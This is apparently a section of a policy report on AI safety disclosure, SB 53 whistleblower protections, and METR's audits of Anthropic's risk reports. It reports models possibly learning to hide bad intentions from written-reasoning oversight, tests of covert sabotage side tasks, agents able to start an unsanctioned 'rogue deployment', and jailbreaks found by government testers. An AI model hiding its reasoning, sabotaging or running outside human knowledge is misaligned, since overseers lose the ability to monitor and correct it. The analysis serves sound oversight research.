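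SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies if employees have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

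The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, though they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The quarterly sharing makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that nobody told them.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have applied to the AI Act since August 2026, cover contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public.

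SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues, but it doesn't list journalists or outside auditors. An employee who tells a visiting evaluator that a monitoring system doesn't work may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. Developers that host evaluators could close this gap by promising in the contract not to punish staff for what they tell the evaluators. The law also offers no reward like the one Brundage proposed, so employees who report false claims take a risk with little prospect of financial gain.

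Some employees resign and speak publicly instead. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) by Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

Robinson's criticism is unusually relevant because in his job he saw how the company turned its test results into public documents. Leaving a senior post is also a sacrifice, and few people would make it over a concern they did not hold. But people who leave may have other grievances, and they see only part of a large company. OpenAI's reply also has some support, since the company had paused work on models that summer.

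Outsiders cannot test the judgement that a culture is "broken" as they could test a claim that a particular system card left out a bad result. If Robinson knows of such an omission, he could give the details to Bonta, whose office could then demand the underlying test records.

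## Whether disclosures and audits change what outsiders believe

Outsiders may ignore an audit, or read it and trust the company more than they should. A disclosure can increase readers' trust in a company, make their beliefs about it more accurate, or change how the company behaves. People often treat evidence of one of these effects as proof of another.

Trust and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose half of all developers are sound, meaning their safeguards work, and a reader starts by giving each developer a 50 per cent chance of being sound. The table compares two cases. In one, every developer publishes a reassuring report, and the reader raises all the estimates to 70 per cent. In the other, audits lead the reader to raise the estimate for sound developers and lower it for unsound ones. The error is the average squared gap between each estimate and the truth (1 for a sound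 developer, 0 for an unsound one).

| | Estimate for sound developers | Estimate for unsound developers | Average trust | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading anything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| After reassuring reports | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.29 |
| After informative audits | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.09 |

The reports increase trust but make readers' beliefs less accurate, while the audits make those beliefs much more accurate without changing average trust. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it shows some participants a true claim and others a false one.

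### Public trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports an experiment with a large sample representative of the US population. Participants put more trust in AI search answers that included reference links, even when the links were wrong or invented. They trusted the system less when it marked how confident it was in its statements, whether the stated confidence was high or low. A system card full of test results might raise casual readers' trust as the links did, though a regulator or business customer has more reason to check the results.

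Warnings can also change what people say about a system more than they change its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people took part with a sycophantic AI, which tends to flatter users and agree with them. One group saw no label. The other groups saw a notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

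The basic notice made no detectable difference. The two sycophancy warnings lowered trust in the AI's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.18 means that a random person who saw the warning would rate the AI lower than a random person who saw no label about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the warning had no effect. The labels had little effect on how far people followed the AI's advice, so a survey of trust alone would have exaggerated their usefulness. The four groups differed only in the label, so the experiment does not show whether a false warning would have lowered trust just as much.

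Studies disagree about whether certificates increase trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), on software that manages people's investments, cites two studies that found labels had no effect on trust. Participants in the first, from 2008, may not have understood the label. The second, from 2024, was about AI certification labels. But Kim and colleagues found in 2016 that seals of approval on shopping websites increased trust and eased customers' concerns. A 2020 study suggested that labels raise trust only when people start out with little of it. If so, a certificate would help an unknown developer more than a well-regarded one, whether or not the unknown developer deserved trust.

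People also disagree about who should issue certificates. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one participant wanted a central body to issue them, so that companies could not make up their own labels. Others cared more about being able to read the certification rules and check the result themselves. The interviews did not measure whether either arrangement made people's beliefs more accurate.

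None of these studies showed people a developer's system card or the results of a safety audit. They suggest that disclosures and audits might change public trust slightly, but give little reason to expect the changes to depend on whether the developer's account is accurate.

### Expert graders

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. OpenAI's overall grade rose from D+ in December 2024 to C in July 2025. The institute noted in July that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had shared more about outside tests of its models. New disclosures therefore probably contributed to the higher grade.

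However, the institute had also changed its indicators between the editions, so the grades don't show how much the disclosures contributed. Graders also can't tell from a published whistleblowing policy whether managers follow it. A better test would have the same experts grade a company on the same criteria before and after reading one new document, and compare both grades with what an auditor found inside the company.

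### What METR saw at Anthropic

Reviewers with private access can question a company's evidence as well as read it. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR had been examining their argument since August.

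According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by another internal team, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which METR's conclusions depended, and followed up on some of the answers.

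If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them instead of dropping them. Anthropic first answered, perhaps entirely sincerely, that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

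METR agreed that the risk was low. Redacted details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 helped persuade it that the newer model's risk was also low. During the review, METR's minor objections fell from 17 to 9 and its significant ones from 6 to 3. These counts do not measure how far METR's estimate of the risk moved, since Anthropic dealt with some objections by rewriting its report and METR added new ones. METR also had to trust much of what Anthropic told it. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power, and had interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers.

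METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) describes more precisely how private information affected METR's views of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The five passages Anthropic redacted from the public version of the report had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions seem to have mattered more.

METR doubted Anthropic's evidence that its training tasks did not reward the model for seeking power. Anthropic shared further results from automated scans of the tasks and described its human checks. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor, although one scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks.

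In another answer, Anthropic disclosed that its test of whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low. It added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for weeks without a major incident, evidence that was available to everyone.

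### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Public evidence mattered even more in METR's next review, which covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model met the company's threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

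Five of the 16 survey respondents had originally given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. In March, METR described all five as having changed their minds. By May, it had learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question (METR, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). One missing answer hardly affects the risk estimate, but the public statement about the survey was inaccurate, and METR had missed the problem the first time.

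A more serious weakness of the survey was that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance". All 16 could have thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model would soon replace a junior researcher, and the survey would still have produced the result Anthropic wanted. METR also suspected that the survey's title and wording encouraged reassuring answers.

METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It based that judgment partly on other private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes. But it relied substantially on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. A reader who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic might wrongly assume that METR had found Anthropic's argument convincing.

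METR has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in each of these reviews. Outsiders would learn little from this if METR always agreed with developers, but private access has also led it to less reassuring conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the main finding was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge.

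### When readers cannot see the evidence

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators would see safety material too sensitive to publish, then share evidence and their reasoned conclusions with the public.

METR's work on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research shows both the value and the limits of this approach. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public sentence may have reflected the company's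 best estimate, but it left out this uncertainty. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Between August and late October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of its training runs and time with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it differed from the company in thinking that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

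The public had to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, because a company worried about the pace of AI development should not publish instructions for speeding it up.

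Readers can still learn from METR's judgement if they trust its competence and independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment "updated many towards shorter timelines", meaning that it led many people to expect very powerful AI sooner. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) This is one newsletter writer's impression, and he thought the speed-up was already obvious. It suggests that a heavily redacted audit can change beliefs, but it isn't evidence that the new beliefs are more accurate.

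The terms of METR's reviews have varied widely. In its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit the published summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR had much deeper access and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. "METR reviewed it" can describe any of these arrangements, so readers need to know the terms of a review before deciding how much weight to give an endorsement.

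METR could measure how much private evidence changes its reviewers' minds by recording one probability after they read only the public report and another after they see everything. The three earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports describe changes in METR's opinions but don't include these numbers. Publishing both numbers would reveal few secrets and let readers see how far the public report alone could have misled them.

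### Investors and customers

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined how the world's largest listed companies discuss AI risks. They studied the 100 largest by market value and a random 100 of the next 900, and searched 539 documents for mentions of 24 risks. Of the 100 largest, 32 per cent publicly acknowledged none of these risks. The estimate for the largest 1,000 was 62 per cent. Among companies in the sample that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent mentioned discrimination and 15 per cent mentioned misalignment.

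In their discussion, Saeri and colleagues argue that companies that disclose AI risks "gain little credit for it, and may even invite criticism". They counted what companies disclosed but did not measure how investors, customers or journalists responded, so the claim is untested. It is plausible, because an investor cannot tell whether a competitor that discloses less has fewer risks or is just less open about them.

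A common way to measure investors' response to an announcement is to compare the company's share price that day with the price expected from the movement of the rest of the market. If a developer's shares fell 4 per cent after a critical audit, on a day when similar companies fell 1 per cent, the audit might explain the other 3 percentage points. Even then, the fall would show only that investors expected lower profits. They might believe the model was dangerous, or think it was safe but fear a lawsuit.

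Some of the most relevant companies have no public share price that could show how investors react to disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample of Saeri and colleagues, which included only companies with listed shares. The same problem arises with enforcement against exaggerated claims. In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for misleading statements about their use of AI. They paid a total of $400,000, but neither had publicly traded shares.

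About 71 per cent of investors who had used automated advisers said professional designations or certifications were very important when choosing a financial adviser, according to survey data from Todd and Seay (2020), cited in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*. People may not buy according to the preferences they report, especially if the certified product costs more.

Companies that choose to disclose also differ from those that don't, which can make disclosure look more effective than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 companies are well run and have an average trust rating of 70, while the other 50 are badly run and average 50. If 40 of the well-run companies disclose their risks but only 10 of the badly run ones do, the companies that disclose will average 66 and those that don't will average 54. Disclosure would appear to add 12 points of trust even though it had no effect.

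The large-company study contains some evidence of this kind of difference. Experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a five-point scale. Among the 100 largest companies, a company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each extra point its sector received. General-purpose AI developers acknowledged the most risks. Comparing the share prices of companies that disclose with those that do not would therefore partly mean comparing technology companies with other businesses.

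The same problem affects audits. A developer that invites METR in may already have been more careful than its competitors, or more worried about its reputation. If it later has fewer accidents than they do, the audit may be only part of the reason. Researchers could learn more by assigning audits or disclosure formats at random, or by studying a law that requires every company of a certain type to disclose.

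### Whether companies change their conduct

Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Downar and colleagues, which found that listed companies in Britain cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent, relative to similar European companies, after the country required them to report emissions in their annual reports. Because the rule applied whether or not a company wanted to disclose, the result is less likely to be explained by more responsible companies choosing to report. But emissions are easier to measure than the risk that a model will deceive its developer, so disclosure might affect AI companies less.

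The evidence that outside evaluations change AI developers' conduct is weaker. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from governments, academics and independent evaluators. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), it found no public record that the developer took a specific, proportionate measure and attributed it to the finding.

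Companies did not necessarily ignore 86 per cent of the warnings, because they may have fixed some faults privately or announced a fix without naming the evaluator who prompted it. If they had privately dealt with half of the 154, they would have responded to 57 per cent of all the findings. A public response also does not prove that the evaluation caused it, since the company's own staff might have found the same fault. The researchers also found effects on public policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

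Outside testing can lead developers to fix faults in their systems. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways round the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. People who read about the faults might trust the companies less, even though the products had become safer.

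For each serious finding, a developer could publish what it changed, or why it changed nothing, and let the evaluator test any repair. Where details would help attackers, the evaluator could confirm only that the original attack no longer worked. Researchers could then count repairs instead of press releases, and a company that fixed its faults would have better evidence of it than a reassuring statement.
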